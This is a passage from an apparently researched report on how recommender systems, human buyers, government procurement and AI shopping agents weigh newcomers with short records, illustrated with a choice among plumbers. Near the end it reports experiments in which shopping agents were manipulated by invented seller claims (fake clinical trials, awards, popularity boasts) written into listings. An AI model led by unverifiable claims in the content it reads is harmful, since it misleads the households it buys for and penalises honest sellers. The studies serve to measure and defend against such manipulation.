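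On the related-images pages, those and other improvements to the data used for ranking raised engagement with little-known items by 18.5%. A separate search pool of promising new items added 16.9%. An explicit bonus for uncertainty, similar to the upper confidence bound, added 3.1%, and a more refined version added another 5.3%. These figures add up results from separate launches over two years, so we can't tell exactly what each method would achieve alone. Still, much of the gain seems to have come from finding new items and judging them properly, and less from the uncertainty bonuses.

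However, correcting a system doesn't always mean ranking new items higher. *From Waste to Discovery* (Fan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) examined videos on the Chinese shopping site Taobao from categories a user hadn't seen recently. The ranking model overestimated clicks on these videos by 14.7%, compared with 4.2% for those from familiar categories. When the team inserted videos from the less familiar categories at random, including brand-new ones, users discovered 0.12% more categories and watched 0.17% fewer videos, but neither change was statistically significant.

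The team did better by returning to videos that the model had scored highly in the previous 30 days but that were never shown for lack of room. Users then discovered 3.47% more categories and finished 2.62% more videos. Those videos were new to the user but not necessarily to the site, so the result is more about variety than cold start. A household's agent could still copy the method by remembering a plumber it narrowly decided against last time.

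### Choosing the right audience for a new item

Exploration also costs less when the platform chooses carefully who sees a new item. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem*, added a filter to Google's short-video recommendations that withholds a new video from viewers who are unlikely to be its natural audience. With invented numbers, it works like this:

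1. The system starts with a prior for the share of viewers a new video satisfies, say Beta(5, 5), which has an average of 50%.
2. It updates this belief as people watch. If the video satisfies nine of its first ten viewers, the belief becomes Beta(14, 6), with an average of 70% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.
3. When the video comes up for another viewer, the ranking model predicts the chance that it will satisfy that person.
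4. The filter removes the video if this prediction is more than two standard deviations below the video's average. Here the cutoff is 50%.

The cutoff gets stricter as evidence accumulates. If the video has satisfied 65 of 90 viewers, its average is still 70%, but the standard deviation has fallen to 4.6 points and the cutoff has risen to 61%. A viewer with a predicted chance of 55% would have seen the video after ten viewings but not after 90.

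In a live test, Wang and colleagues made 20% fewer exploratory recommendations, yet the catalogue of videos the main system could recommend grew by 10%. Viewers were also significantly more satisfied with the new videos they saw.

In an earlier paper, *Item Level Exploration Traffic Allocation in Large-scale Recommendation Systems*, much of the same team studied how much exposure each video should get (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024). They point out that equal shares are wasteful because some videos will find an audience without help, while others won't even with it. Their system predicts each video's chance of becoming established at different levels of exposure. A strong candidate gets only as much as it needs, and a middling one gets the maximum. A weak one gets more only if early viewers like it, since the prediction may have been wrong. Google put the system into use, but the paper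 gives no figure for its effect on viewers.

Both ideas apply to plumbers. Many firms in Jobber's survey were already steadily booked, so a trial would be wasted on them. A household's agent can't look for a better household for B, but it can choose which jobs to offer him, such as a dripping tap rather than the boiler.

### From a feed to a single repair

If a dull video wastes ten seconds of a viewer's time, and that time is worth 20 dollars an hour, the viewer loses about 5.6 cents, compared with 1,000 dollars for a bad repair. If an untested video and an untested plumber are equally likely to disappoint, trying the plumber once has the same expected cost as trying 18,000 videos. A viewer can also swipe away from a dull video at once, but a household may not discover a bad joint for months.

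Plumbers also produce information much more slowly. The lowest threshold in Google's experiment was 100 positive reactions within a week. If B does 200 jobs a year, 100 jobs will take him six months, and many of those customers will leave no rating. The platforms' success with many quick trials is therefore weak evidence that trials of individual plumbers would work.

The people who benefit also differ. Someone who watches short videos every day may sit through a dull one today and enjoy a better catalogue next month, but a household that hires a plumber every three years mostly helps other customers when it tries an unknown one. Even on a platform, some users may lose out. Airbnb's boost left total bookings unchanged, but some guests may still have ended up with worse homes.

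A platform may reasonably accept such exchanges because it needs both sides of its market. *Cold Start to Improve Market Thickness on Online Advertising Platforms* explains that advertisers whose new ads fail to get started may leave, which thins the market for those who remain. A platform that loses sellers loses income, so it has a reason to promote newcomers. The household's agent does not share this reason because it acts for only one side.

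A feed also has many slots, so it can show new items while keeping the best matches at the top. *Building a Scalable, Effective, and Steerable Search and Ranking Platform* (Celikik, Kurennoy and colleagues, 2024) describes how Zalando, a European online fashion shop, does this. The system uses its normal ranking for the top places in a list. From a chosen position onward, each place has a fixed probability of going to a new item instead of the next item in the ranking. If this starts at the fifth of 24 places with a probability of 10%, the customer sees two new items on average. The team introduced this method together with a new ranking model, so the gains they report don't isolate the method's effect.

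A first-page impression on Airbnb gives a home the chance to be noticed, but the guest still decides whether to book it. The nearest equivalent for plumber B is a place on the shortlist, which is a form of consideration rather than a subsidised trial. A trial would replace the best choice, because a repair needs only one plumber. If the agent shows the household A, B and one other plumber with an honest estimate for each, the household can still choose A. B does take up some of the household's attention and displaces whoever would have had his place, which matters more on a list of three than on a page of holiday homes. If the agent books without asking, the household never sees a shortlist, so B can't be promoted this way.

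Airbnb's improved estimates are easier to apply to a purchasing agent than its boost, because a better estimate helps the household that receives it. A developer could estimate C's quality from licensed plumbers of similar size in the same area. The developer could test the method on plumbers with long records by hiding their ratings, and then check it against actual newcomers.

If the developer wanted to test trials as well, it could assign whole towns to the treatment or control group. Plumbers work locally, so nearly all of a plumber's customers would be in the same group as the plumber. Google had to create this separation artificially for video, but the developer could achieve much of it without hiding any plumber from the households he serves.

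## How human buyers treat newcomers

A developer needs a baseline before it tests its agent on whole towns. If households that choose for themselves pass B over as often as the agent does, the agent hasn't made his position worse, though it could still improve it. Studies of how shoppers, employers and governments treat someone with little or no record show that people set a fairly low standard for the agent to beat.

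### Shoppers and review counts

Shoppers tend to give too much weight to the number of reviews. For *The Love of Large Numbers* (2017), the psychologist Derek Powell and three colleagues asked people to choose between phone cases that differed in average rating and number of reviews. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Favor Highly-Reviewed Products, Even When They Shouldn’t*, participants routinely chose the case with more reviews, often even when both cases had low ratings. A second online experiment produced similar results.

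When both ratings are low, the product with more reviews is usually the worse choice. More reviews make a score more reliable, so a buyer can be fairly sure that a product with hundreds of poor reviews is poor. Suppose two plumbers each have 60% good ratings, one from 400 jobs and the other from five. With the prior used earlier for A, B and C (a typical rate of 85%, weighted as 20 jobs), their expected rates are 61% and 80%. If a bad job costs 1,000 dollars, hiring the plumber with 400 ratings costs the household an expected 188 dollars more than hiring the other. Powell's team based its model of how people should choose on a large set of Amazon reviews.

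If plumbers A and B charge the same, a household that always picks the one with the longer record chooses correctly, because A's 93% is above the typical rate. But it will still pick A when B is cheap enough to be the better choice.

Heck, Seiling and Bröder, in *The Love of Large Numbers Revisited*, call the habit a popularity bias and explain it with a coherence model, in which people try to form one consistent picture from the information they have. If the model is right, shoppers aren't attempting a statistical calculation, so a lesson in statistics may not change what they buy. Software can easily do the calculation, unless its developer has trained it to copy shoppers' choices.

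Choosing a phone case in an online study is different from spending money, but buyers in a real market also pay more when a seller has a track record. *The Value of Reputation on eBay* (2006), by Paul Resnick and three colleagues, reports an experiment in which an established dealer sold matched lots of vintage postcards, some under his usual name and some under new ones. Buyers were willing to pay about 8% more under the established name. They had no way of knowing that the same dealer was behind every sale, so the difference may have been a fair price for the risk of buying from an unknown seller.

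### Goodwill toward small firms

In a 2023 Gallup poll, 65% of Americans expressed a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in small business, compared with 14% for big business. The poll didn't measure what they would give up to support a small firm.

People tend to overstate what they would pay, even when researchers ask for a specific amount. In *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (2005), James Murphy and colleagues compared hypothetical and actual payments across 28 studies. The median ratio of hypothetical to actual payments was 1.35, and some ratios were far higher. At the median, a household that says it would pay 20 dollars extra for a small local plumber would actually pay about 15. This is only a rough correction, because the studies weren't about small firms in particular.

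A wish to support small firms also does little to help an agent choose among A, B and C, since all three may work alone and live in the same town. A's 400 ratings don't make him a large business. The preference matters more when the list includes a national chain.

Some households want to give a beginner a chance, and they can tell the agent how much that is worth to them. If a household says 60 dollars and means it, B is the better choice for that household at A's price. V already includes what the household wants, so hiring him isn't a subsidised trial. An agent that assumed the same preference from a national poll would be spending one household's money based on other people's answers.

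### What a first job did for online workers

Employers face much the same choice when they consider someone who has never held a job. In *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, Pallais (2013) measured the value of a first job on oDesk, an online marketplace where mostly American employers hired remote workers around the world. She invited data-entry workers who charged three dollars an hour or less to apply for a ten-hour job. Of the 3,767 who applied, she hired 952 at random and used the rest as a control group.

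The job was to copy census records into a spreadsheet. Pallais then gave the workers public ratings from one to five, based on measures such as speed, accuracy and whether they had followed instructions. Half of those she hired could also get a detailed, factual comment on their work. The others got at most a line saying it had been a pleasure to work with them. Her university's ethics committee allowed detailed comments only for workers rated at least four, so the experiment couldn't test the effect of such comments on workers with lower ratings.

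| Workers | Outcome over the next two months | Not hired | Hired, brief comment | Hired, detailed comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier oDesk job | Found other work | 12% | 30% | little different from brief comment |
| No earlier oDesk job | Average earnings | $10 | $27 | little different from brief comment |
| Earlier oDesk jobs | Found other work | 55% | 53% | 69% |
| Earlier oDesk jobs | Average earnings | $121 | $101 | $187 |

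One job with an ordinary rating nearly tripled the later earnings of people who had no record. It made no significant difference to people who already had a record, but a factual account of their work helped them. Across both groups, getting one of these jobs raised earnings by about $20 after two months and about $66 after six.

The workers probably learned little from ten hours of copying records, and the timing suggests that they got more work because of the ratings. For nine to eleven days, other employers could see that Pallais had hired these workers but not how she had rated them. The workers were no more likely than the control group to get other jobs during the week they worked for her, but they were more likely to in the week after the ratings appeared. By the same reasoning, a household that hires B and leaves no review does little to help him get hired by strangers.

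A review's content also matters. Among workers with high ratings, a comment that mentioned a missed deadline reduced later earnings by an average of $35, while one that mentioned a met deadline raised them by $24. Facts about speed and accuracy had no clear effect, perhaps because they came at the end of the comment, where employers had to click to see them. A household's agent that reminds its user to review B could therefore suggest a first sentence such as "He came when he said he would and the tap hasn't dripped since."

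### Who paid for the first jobs

Pallais paid for the experiment herself, with support from a research fund and two fellow economists. Each hire cost an average of $16.64, or about $15,800 in all, and took roughly five minutes of her time. She had no use for the spreadsheets, but an employer who needed them would often have been disappointed. About 18% of the workers never returned the file or logged any hours. Another 5% charged for time but sent nothing back, and of those who sent their work, 30% got more than a third of the cells wrong.

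An ordinary employer would have borne these losses while the good workers took their new ratings to other employers. Workers couldn't pay the employer in advance to make up for this, because oDesk didn't allow negative wages. Pallais argues that employers therefore hire too few beginners, which is the same problem the town has with B.

The workers Pallais hired could have gained by taking jobs from others. To check, she compared employment in oDesk's 74 job categories before and after the experiment. It rose more in the categories where her workers were looking for jobs. She estimates that total work increased by about 950 hours a week, while the people she had hired worked about 1,010 extra hours, so they seem to have displaced few others. She also estimates that wages in the affected categories fell by an average of about 22 cents an hour, so established workers bore part of the cost and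 employers benefited.

She values the additional work over six months at about $52,000 in earnings and $2,800 in profits for employers. After subtracting the value of everyone's time under cautious assumptions, she finds a net benefit of just over $2,700. This estimate is weaker evidence than the results for individual workers, because she didn't randomly choose which categories to affect, and the calculation leaves out firms outside oDesk.

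Still, someone with no stake in the individual hires made the market better off by paying for them. Pallais suggests simulated jobs that test a worker's skill and diligence. A trade body or a town could fund such tests for plumbers, rather than send beginners into homes at random. Plumbers could spend a day in a college workshop, where an inspector would check the pipe joints they make, including those a customer would never see. Every household's agent could use the results, and no household would have to risk a flood.

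B could also cut his price, as the household's agent would need him to, but many beginners don't. Ahmed, Tirmazee and Wu (2025), in *Beliefs, Reputation, and Barriers to Entry in Online Labor Markets*, surveyed novice freelancers and found two likely reasons. The freelancers believe employers take a low wage as a sign of low quality, and they are unsure of their own ability. An agent could remove the first worry by telling B it won't count a low quote against him, if that is true.

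### Recruiters and the value of an unusual applicant

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, studied an earlier stage, the decision about whom to interview. They used 88,666 applications to a large American company for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. Its recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their applications alone, and only about one in ten interviews led to a hire.

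The company's recruiters were poor judges of who would succeed. Among the people they interviewed, those they seemed to prefer were no more likely to be hired, and perhaps slightly less. Applicants were matched to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much stricter than others, but the stricter ones didn't select better candidates.

Li and colleagues compared these choices with those of two algorithms. Both started with records from 2016 and 2017 and kept learning from results as they went through later applications. The conventional algorithm selected the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The exploring algorithm added a bonus for applicants whose backgrounds differed from those in its data. In an invented example, one applicant has a predicted chance of 20% and a familiar background worth a bonus of 5 points, while another has a chance of 15% and an unusual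 background worth 15 points. The conventional algorithm ranks the first applicant higher, but the exploring algorithm ranks the second higher, by 30 points to 25.

| Who chose the interviewees | Estimated share hired | Share who were Black or Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Conventional algorithm | 32% | 4.2% |
| Exploring algorithm | 27% | 24.3% |

Both algorithms therefore did much better than the recruiters on the company's own measure of quality, but they selected very different applicants. The conventional algorithm cut the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees by more than half, while the exploring algorithm more than doubled it. Both selected more women than the recruiters did. In an extension, the exploring algorithm still selected more Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did, even without information on race, ethnicity or gender.

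The comparison between the two algorithms is less certain because the company never interviewed most of the people they selected. Li and colleagues had to estimate the hiring rates from similar applicants whom it did interview. The exploring algorithm's estimated rate was five hires per 100 interviews lower, possibly because it picked some weaker candidates in order to learn. In a separate check on people the company had interviewed, 10.7% of those whom only the exploring algorithm ranked in the top half were hired, against 8.2% of those whom only the conventional one ranked there, but the difference was not significant. The evidence that exploration can beat careless human screening is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it beats a conventional algorithm.

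"Quality" here also means that the company made an offer and the applicant accepted, so any prejudice in the interviews would affect the results. For the few employees with later records, both algorithms' scores seemed to match performance ratings and promotions better than scores from a model of the recruiters' preferences did.

An exploration bonus is safer here than it was for the household, because the algorithm's upper confidence bound only determines who gets an interview, and the company can still turn anyone down. A purchasing agent could similarly use a bonus to choose which sellers to phone, then use an estimate without the bonus to choose whom to hire.

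### What a "neutral" rating means in government purchasing

American federal agencies must generally consider bidders' past performance when they award negotiated contracts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the “Past Performance” of Federal Contractors*. But under *41 U.S.C. § 1126*, reproduced on FindLaw, a bidder without a record "may not be evaluated favorably or unfavorably" on past performance.

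The government has recently been rewriting the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook that puts such statutes into practice. *FAR Overhaul Class Deviations* describes the executive order behind the rewrite, under which the rulebook should keep only provisions required by statute or essential to sound procurement. A statute protects bidders without a record, so agencies can't drop that protection by shortening the rulebook.

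The surrounding rules are changing, though. Edwards, in *The Revolutionary Overhaul of FAR Part 15*, calls the part that contains them, on negotiated contracts, the most important in the regulation. In early 2026, the new Part 15 was still a model text that had not gone through public notice and comment, according to The Nash & Cibinic Report. Mansfield (2026) found that its drafters had removed a sentence requiring agencies to describe their general approach to evaluating past performance. Mansfield doesn't count this as the loss of a nonstatutory requirement, so other rules may still require the description. It matters especially to bidders without a record, because "neither favorably nor unfavorably" can mean several things.

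Under a final rule published in the Federal Register in 1995, firms without relevant history were to receive a "neutral" evaluation. When the government proposed to define this as one that neither rewards nor penalises them, a group of procurement lawyers asked for a more exact definition. In comments reproduced by Venable (1997), they pointed out that an agency could leave such a firm unrated, give it a moderate rating, or give it the average rating of the other bidders.

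How an agency scores a newcomer's missing record can decide who wins. In an invented example, an agency gives up to 60 points for past performance and up to 40 for price. The lowest bid gets all 40 price points, and higher bids get proportionally fewer. An established firm with a perfect record bids 130 dollars and scores 60 for performance and 31 for price, for a total of 91. A newcomer bids 100 dollars and gets all 40 points for price, so it needs about 51 points for past performance to match the established firm.

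| Meaning of "neutral" | Newcomer's score | Established firm's score | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrated, so only price counts for the newcomer | 40 out of 40, or 100% | 91% | Newcomer |
| Moderate, or 30 of the 60 points | 70% | 91% | Established firm |
| Average of the other bidders, here 60 points | 100% | 91% | Newcomer |

With a moderate rating, the newcomer would have to bid less than 32.50 dollars, a quarter of its rival's price, to win. The agency has rewarded the rival for its good record without marking the newcomer down for lacking one, but when past performance carries most of the weight, this has much the same effect as a penalty.

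In an Air Force purchase described in a decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears complaints from losing bidders, past performance was "significantly more important than price". The Air Force could rate its confidence in a bidder as high, significant, satisfactory, unknown, little or none. A newcomer rated "unknown" can lose to a more expensive firm rated "high" even when every official follows the rule.

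Newcomers fare better when buyers judge a bidder's record as pass or fail. Some agencies buy from the cheapest bidder whose offer is technically acceptable. Wifcon's *FAR 15.305 (a)(2)* includes a GAO decision about an agency that left past performance out of such a purchase because it reasoned that it would have to treat an unknown record as acceptable. GAO saw no basis to object. A household could do something similar by asking for the cheapest licensed plumber. B and C would then compete with A on price alone, but the household would ignore A's 400 ratings.

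The household's agent can avoid this problem by estimating what each record is worth in dollars, as in the earlier comparison of A, B and C. If it only labels a record "neutral" or "unknown", whoever makes the choice has to decide how much a good record is worth, and the phone-case experiments suggest that people will often overvalue one.

### Choosing a newcomer's starting score

A purchaser that rewards good records must give newcomers some starting score, and that choice affects who bids. US senators had worried that past-performance scores were keeping small and new firms out of federal contracting. The Government Accountability Office looked at dozens of purchases in 2011 and identified only one in which bidders lacked relevant past performance. Newcomers may have stayed away because they expected to lose, but the inquiry couldn't establish this. European Union rules, by contrast, mostly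 barred public buyers from considering past performance when comparing bids until recently.

In *Past Performance and Entry in Procurement*, Butler, Carbone and colleagues (2020) recount this dispute and test it in a laboratory in Rome. The 243 participants played a game with three auctions in a row. Two established firms competed in every auction. The lowest bidder won, then chose whether to deliver high quality, at a cost of 2 euros, or low quality, at 1.50 euros. Before the last auction, a third firm could give up a sure payment of 1 euro to enter. This entrant could produce low quality for only 12.5 cents.

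In the basic version, past quality made no difference. In the other versions, an established firm that had just delivered high quality received twice its bid if it won the next auction. Such a firm could bid as little as 75 cents and still cover the cost of low quality, so an entrant would have to bid about 74 cents to be sure of beating it. The entrant's earnings at that price depended on its starting score.

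| Entrant's starting score | Payment on a 74-cent bid | Profit after costs | Compared with the sure 1 euro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a poor record (paid its bid) | €0.74 | €0.62 | Better to stay out |
| Average (paid 1.5 times its bid) | €1.11 | €0.99 | About equal |
| Same as the best record (paid twice its bid) | €1.48 | €1.36 | Better to enter |

The participants broadly followed these incentives. Compared with the basic version, entry fell when entrants started with the lowest score, though not significantly, and rose by 8 to 10 percentage points when they started with the average or best score. Rewarding past quality also raised quality, as intended. In the first auction, 18% of winners delivered high quality in the basic version, compared with about 80% in the others, whatever the entrant's score.

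When newcomers started with an average score, the buyer's payments, including the bonuses, were about 4% higher than in the basic version, which wasn't a statistically significant difference. When they started with the best score, payments were about 13% higher, a significant difference. Butler and colleagues had not expected the buyer to pay so little extra and can't fully explain it, but the bonuses may have made it harder for the established firms to keep prices up. When they combined price, quality and entry into a single measure of the buyer's welfare, the average starting score did best, even when they gave entry no weight of its own.

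The results depend partly on how the game works. The entrant always has lower costs, which an agent can't assume about B. The entrant also appears only in the last auction, where no firm has a financial reason to deliver high quality, so the experiment can show that a fair starting score attracts newcomers but not that they do good work. The experiment also leaves out firms that change their names. If a bad record earns a multiplier of 1 and no record earns 1.5, a firm that has just delivered poor quality would do better to re-register as a newcomer. An average starting score is safe only if the purchaser can recognise the same firm under a new name.

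## How AI agents choose among listings with long and short records

When a language model does the buying, any starting score it gives newcomers comes from its training rather than a written rule, so researchers can only infer the score by altering listings and recording which ones the model picks. Nearly all such tests use products sold online, so they give only indirect evidence of how a model would choose a plumber.

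### The weight of a review count

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* reports experiments in ACES, a mock online shop. Each page shows eight products of one kind, such as toothpastes, staplers or washing machines, in two rows of four. The AI agent gets a screenshot and an instruction to buy one for a typical person. Between trials, the researchers shuffled the products, moved badges such as "Overall Pick" between them, and randomly changed each product's price, rating and number of reviews. Because the changes were random, the researchers can tell how much each change affected the agent's choice. The agent can see how many reviews a product has but can't read them, because the shop has no product pages to open.

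The researchers then fitted a conditional logit, a standard model of choice, which gives each listing a utility:

utility = position and badge effects + *a* × ln(price) + *b* × rating + *c* × ln(number of reviews) + a constant for the product

The probability that the agent picks a listing is *e* raised to that listing's utility, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all eight listings. The constant accounts for the brand and everything else that stays fixed, so *c* measures the effect of showing a different number of reviews for the same product. The last three rows below are calculated from the coefficients.

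| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient on ln(price) | −1.623 | −1.612 | −2.190 |
| Coefficient on rating, per star | 4.913 | 8.300 | 5.388 |
| Coefficient on ln(number of reviews) | 0.415 | 0.739 | 0.501 |
| Odds of selection with 1,000 reviews, compared with 10 | 7 times | 30 times | 10 times |
| Rating lead with the same effect | 0.39 stars | 0.41 stars | 0.43 stars |
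| Price cut that would make up for having 10 | 69% | 88% | 65% |

For Claude, having 100 times as many reviews raises a listing's utility by 0.415 × ln(100), or 1.91. That makes the odds of choosing it about seven times as high (*e*^1.91) and has the same effect as a rating 0.39 stars higher (1.91 / 4.913). The number of reviews affects GPT-4.1's choices much more, but so does the rating, so the effect of reviews measured in stars is nearly the same for all three models.

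Plumber A's 400 ratings are also a hundred times B's four. The formula can't be applied to Plumber C, who has no ratings, because zero has no logarithm.

These figures extrapolate well beyond what the researchers tested. They multiplied each product's real review count by a random factor, and about 95% of those factors lay between one seventh and seven. The products came from Amazon, where popular items have very long records. A sample page from the project lists two toothpastes with over 44,000 reviews each. The calculation assumes that a pattern found mostly among products with many reviews continues down to ten reviews. The real penalty could be milder, or it could be harsher if a model treats ten reviews as a warning sign.

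With that caution, the coefficients imply that these agents would hire B too often. If a site shows A's 93% as 4.65 stars and B's perfect record as 5.0, B's lead of 0.35 stars makes up for most of his shortage of reviews. In a choice between the two at equal prices, with everything else the same, Claude would pick B about 45% of the time, GPT-4.1 38% and Gemini 40%, although the household does better with A, by 51 dollars on the earlier estimate. The agents take B's four perfect ratings nearly at face value, and the bonus they give for a long record corrects only part of that mistake. They cannot make the same mistake with C, who has no rating.

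### When a longer record should count

In the fitted formula, extra reviews add the same amount to a product's appeal whether its rating is good or bad. That can't be right if the review count only shows how reliable the rating is, because a long record of poor ratings should then count against a product, as in Powell's phone-case experiments.

Suppose the average product has 4.3 stars and the agent gives this average the weight of 20 reviews. For a product rated 4.6, the best estimate is 4.40 stars with 10 reviews and 4.59 with 1,000. For one rated 4.0, it is 4.20 with 10 reviews and 4.01 with 1,000. The longer record should therefore raise the estimate for the better product by 0.19 stars and lower it for the worse one by the same amount. A flat bonus of 0.4 stars for a longer record is about twice what the better product should get, and it raises the worse product's estimate when it should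 lower it.

The effect of doubling the reviews is better evidence because it lies within the tested range. If a product rated 4.6 goes from 5,000 reviews to 10,000, the best estimate of its quality rises by less than a thousandth of a star. Yet a seller that doubled its reviews could raise its price by 19% with Claude, 37% with GPT-4.1 or 17% with Gemini and be just as likely to make the sale. The rating's greater reliability can't explain so large a premium.

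The models may be right to give weight to the number of reviews. A product with many reviews has probably sold well, perhaps for good reasons that its rating doesn't capture. A plumber with 400 rated jobs has at least stayed in business long enough to do them. If plumbers with more reviews do better repairs than others with the same rating, an agent should use the count. But the count also depends on how long a seller has been on the site and, as on Steam, on how insistently the site asks for reviews. Once many agents favor high counts, the counts also partly reflect the agents' earlier choices.

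The ACES results can't show whether the models ever use the review count properly. The formula has no term that lets the count's effect depend on the rating, and most of the altered ratings were probably still good. A product with 4.5 stars, for example, could end up with anything from 4.1 to 4.9. A proper test would offer the models pairs of poorly rated products, one with a long record and one with a short record, as Powell's team did with human shoppers.

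*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) found that a higher rating raised a product's chance of selection by 30 to 80 percentage points in 14 of 17 models, compared with about 5 points among people. When ratings were equal, the models became much more sensitive to price, and some chose almost entirely by it. The study suggests that agents look first for a clear difference in ratings and decide by price if there isn't one. A low price might then do little for C, because such an agent would first have to decide how to compare a missing rating with 4.65 stars.

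Agents can also overlook a small advantage. In another ACES test, seven listings were identical and the eighth had a rating 0.1 stars higher. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose the better one in 29% of trials and GPT-4.1 in 15%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash never failed. In a similar test with prices, all three almost always chose the listing that was 10% cheaper. When models failed these tests, they sometimes said that they preferred the "standard" price or that the better offer might be a display error. A newcomer who has to undercut rivals could lose business if an agent reasons this way.

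The household can change these weights by telling the agent what it cares about. When the researchers told the agents to ignore position and give priority to price, the price coefficients grew to between three and six times their former size, and the coefficients on ratings and review counts fell. If B charges less than A, that instruction helps him. But the household could then be too ready to hire him, because the instruction also reduces the weight given to A's real advantage.

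All three models now have successors. A later poster on *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* names Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, and reports that agents still prefer products that are cheaper, better rated and more reviewed. It gives no coefficients, and the old ones may not apply to the newer models. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final version, the model switched from slightly favoring the bottom row to favoring the top one, and one fitness watch's share fell by 25 percentage points.

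The original tests also left out models that reason at length before answering. Wadi and Ma (2026) varied the reasoning effort of five models across 7,000 shopping sessions and compared the results with field data on people. A product's position influenced the final choice mainly at low effort. They suggest that the details shown in a listing may matter more than its placement once people delegate their searches. More reasoning might therefore help a good seller listed at the bottom of a page, but not one whose listing contains little information.

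### Known and unknown names

Some sellers have a record in the model's training data as well as on the page. A model has probably read a great deal about a national plumbing chain and nothing about seller B. *Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) measured the effect of this familiarity, mainly with skincare products. Each list contained one real brand, such as CeraVe, and nine invented ones that the models didn't recognise. All ten had the same price, ingredients, 4.5-star rating and 5,000 reviews. GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials, compared with about 67 expected by chance.

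When the two products were identical, an invented brand won only about 5% of head-to-head comparisons, but Chu and Hou estimate that a small advantage would offset this preference. The invented brand would win half the time with a rating 0.075 stars higher, a price 7.3% lower, or 1.6 times as many reviews. They estimated these thresholds by drawing a straight line between the result for identical products and the result for the smallest advantage they tested.

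The models also differed widely, which the pooled thresholds don't show. At the smallest rating advantage, the invented brand won 92% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 83% with Gemini, but only 22% with Claude. With Claude, a higher rating alone never raised the brand's win rate above about 43%. When the invented brand was clearly better on the specifications as a whole, it won about 97% of comparisons across the three models.

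How often an agent chooses a product at equal prices is a poor guide to how strongly it prefers that product. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured the strength of preference in money. They matched two products on price, rating and number of reviews, added a sentence to one of them, and raised its price until the agent chose it only half the time. For six of the sentences they tested, the agent chose the product with the added sentence at least 95% of the time at equal prices. Yet the price increase that cancelled this advantage ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, or from $1.60 to $21.40 on $100 headphones.

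Neither A nor B is likely to be famous enough for a model to recognize, so familiarity shouldn't affect the choice between them. It matters more when the shortlist includes a chain. If the skincare result carried over, the model would always choose the chain when price and record were equal, but on a 120-dollar job a local plumber with an equally good record could offset that preference by charging 9 dollars less. The discount needed would depend on the chain. In a smaller test with cables and batteries, the real brand again won whenever the products were identical, but a rival with a slightly higher rating beat Duracell 67% of the time and Anker only 43%.

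However, every invented brand had 5,000 reviews, so the experiment tested unknown names with long records. A plumber whom the whole neighborhood knows but nobody has rated online is the reverse case. The results also suggest that a lack of reviews could be a bigger problem for B than its name, since 1.6 times as many reviews were enough to overcome a famous name, and A has a hundred times as many as B.

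Fame may also matter less when a separate search step comes first. Chu and Hou tried a simple search tool that compared product descriptions with the customer's request. When the tool passed only the five closest matches to the model, the real brand usually wasn't among them, so the model couldn't choose it. Commercial search systems are more complex and may well favor prominent brands.

### Claims that nobody has checked

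If a model chooses a familiar brand because it has no other information, a seller can supply some, true or false. Chu and Hou kept the products identical and added made-up evidence to the unknown brand's description. The moderate version claimed that dermatologists had helped develop the product and that a trial with 120 people had confirmed its effect. The table shows how often the unknown brand then beat the real one.

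| Invented evidence | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild: dermatologists gave advice | 14% | 15% | 12% |
| Moderate: dermatologists and a clinical trial | 55% | 69% | 99% |
| Strong: a famous university, a journal article and an award | 9% | 93% | 100% |

Claude seems to have treated the strongest claims as implausible, though three levels are too few to establish a pattern. The other two models recommended the product more readily as the claims grew bolder. Averaged over the three models, the moderate version had as much effect as 0.17 extra stars, a 15% discount or nearly twice as many reviews. Ordinary sales pressure, such as a warning that stock was running out, had little effect on Claude or Gemini.

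Honest newcomers lose most from this false evidence. In a list of ten products, one invented brand that used it cut the real brand's share of recommendations from 100% to 20%. When all nine invented brands made the same sort of claim, the real brand's share recovered to 94%. In the 1,414 trials where only some invented brands made the claim, the models never recommended an invented brand that didn't. A plumber like C, whose page truthfully lists a licence and a phone number, could lose to another newcomer who makes up an award, and then to the national chain once every newcomer has made one up.

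Sellers can also claim that their products are popular. Buecheler and colleagues tested the effect of adding sentences such as "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" in 113,472 trials on seven models, using headphones and coffee machines. They also tested Jev, a model that gives a probability for each choice instead of writing an answer. Most of the additions had little effect on its choices, but the strongest claims of popularity did change them. Giving such a claim some weight isn't necessarily a mistake, since it could be true, but the agent couldn't check it, and the two products already showed the same number of reviews.

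The agent should give sellers credit for claims it can confirm. It can look up C's licence number in a public register, but an award from an institute it can't find should count for nothing, or count against the seller. Ignoring everything sellers write about themselves would protect the household from false claims, but it would leave C with nothing to show.

### Filling a gap with a preconception

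The website that carries a listing can influence an agent much as a brand name does. Song, Park and colleagues studied this in *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) with 12 models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek-v4-Flash. They gave the models 4,822 requests for products, accommodation and research papers. Each model searched the web, received up to ten results and selected those it would show the user. A separate model, which couldn't see where the results came from, judged which of the user's requirements each result met. The team compared results from different websites that met the same requirements, and rotated every list so that each result appeared in every position.

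All 12 models favored some websites and avoided others, and they largely agreed on which. Every model favored Walmart. Most favored Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia.

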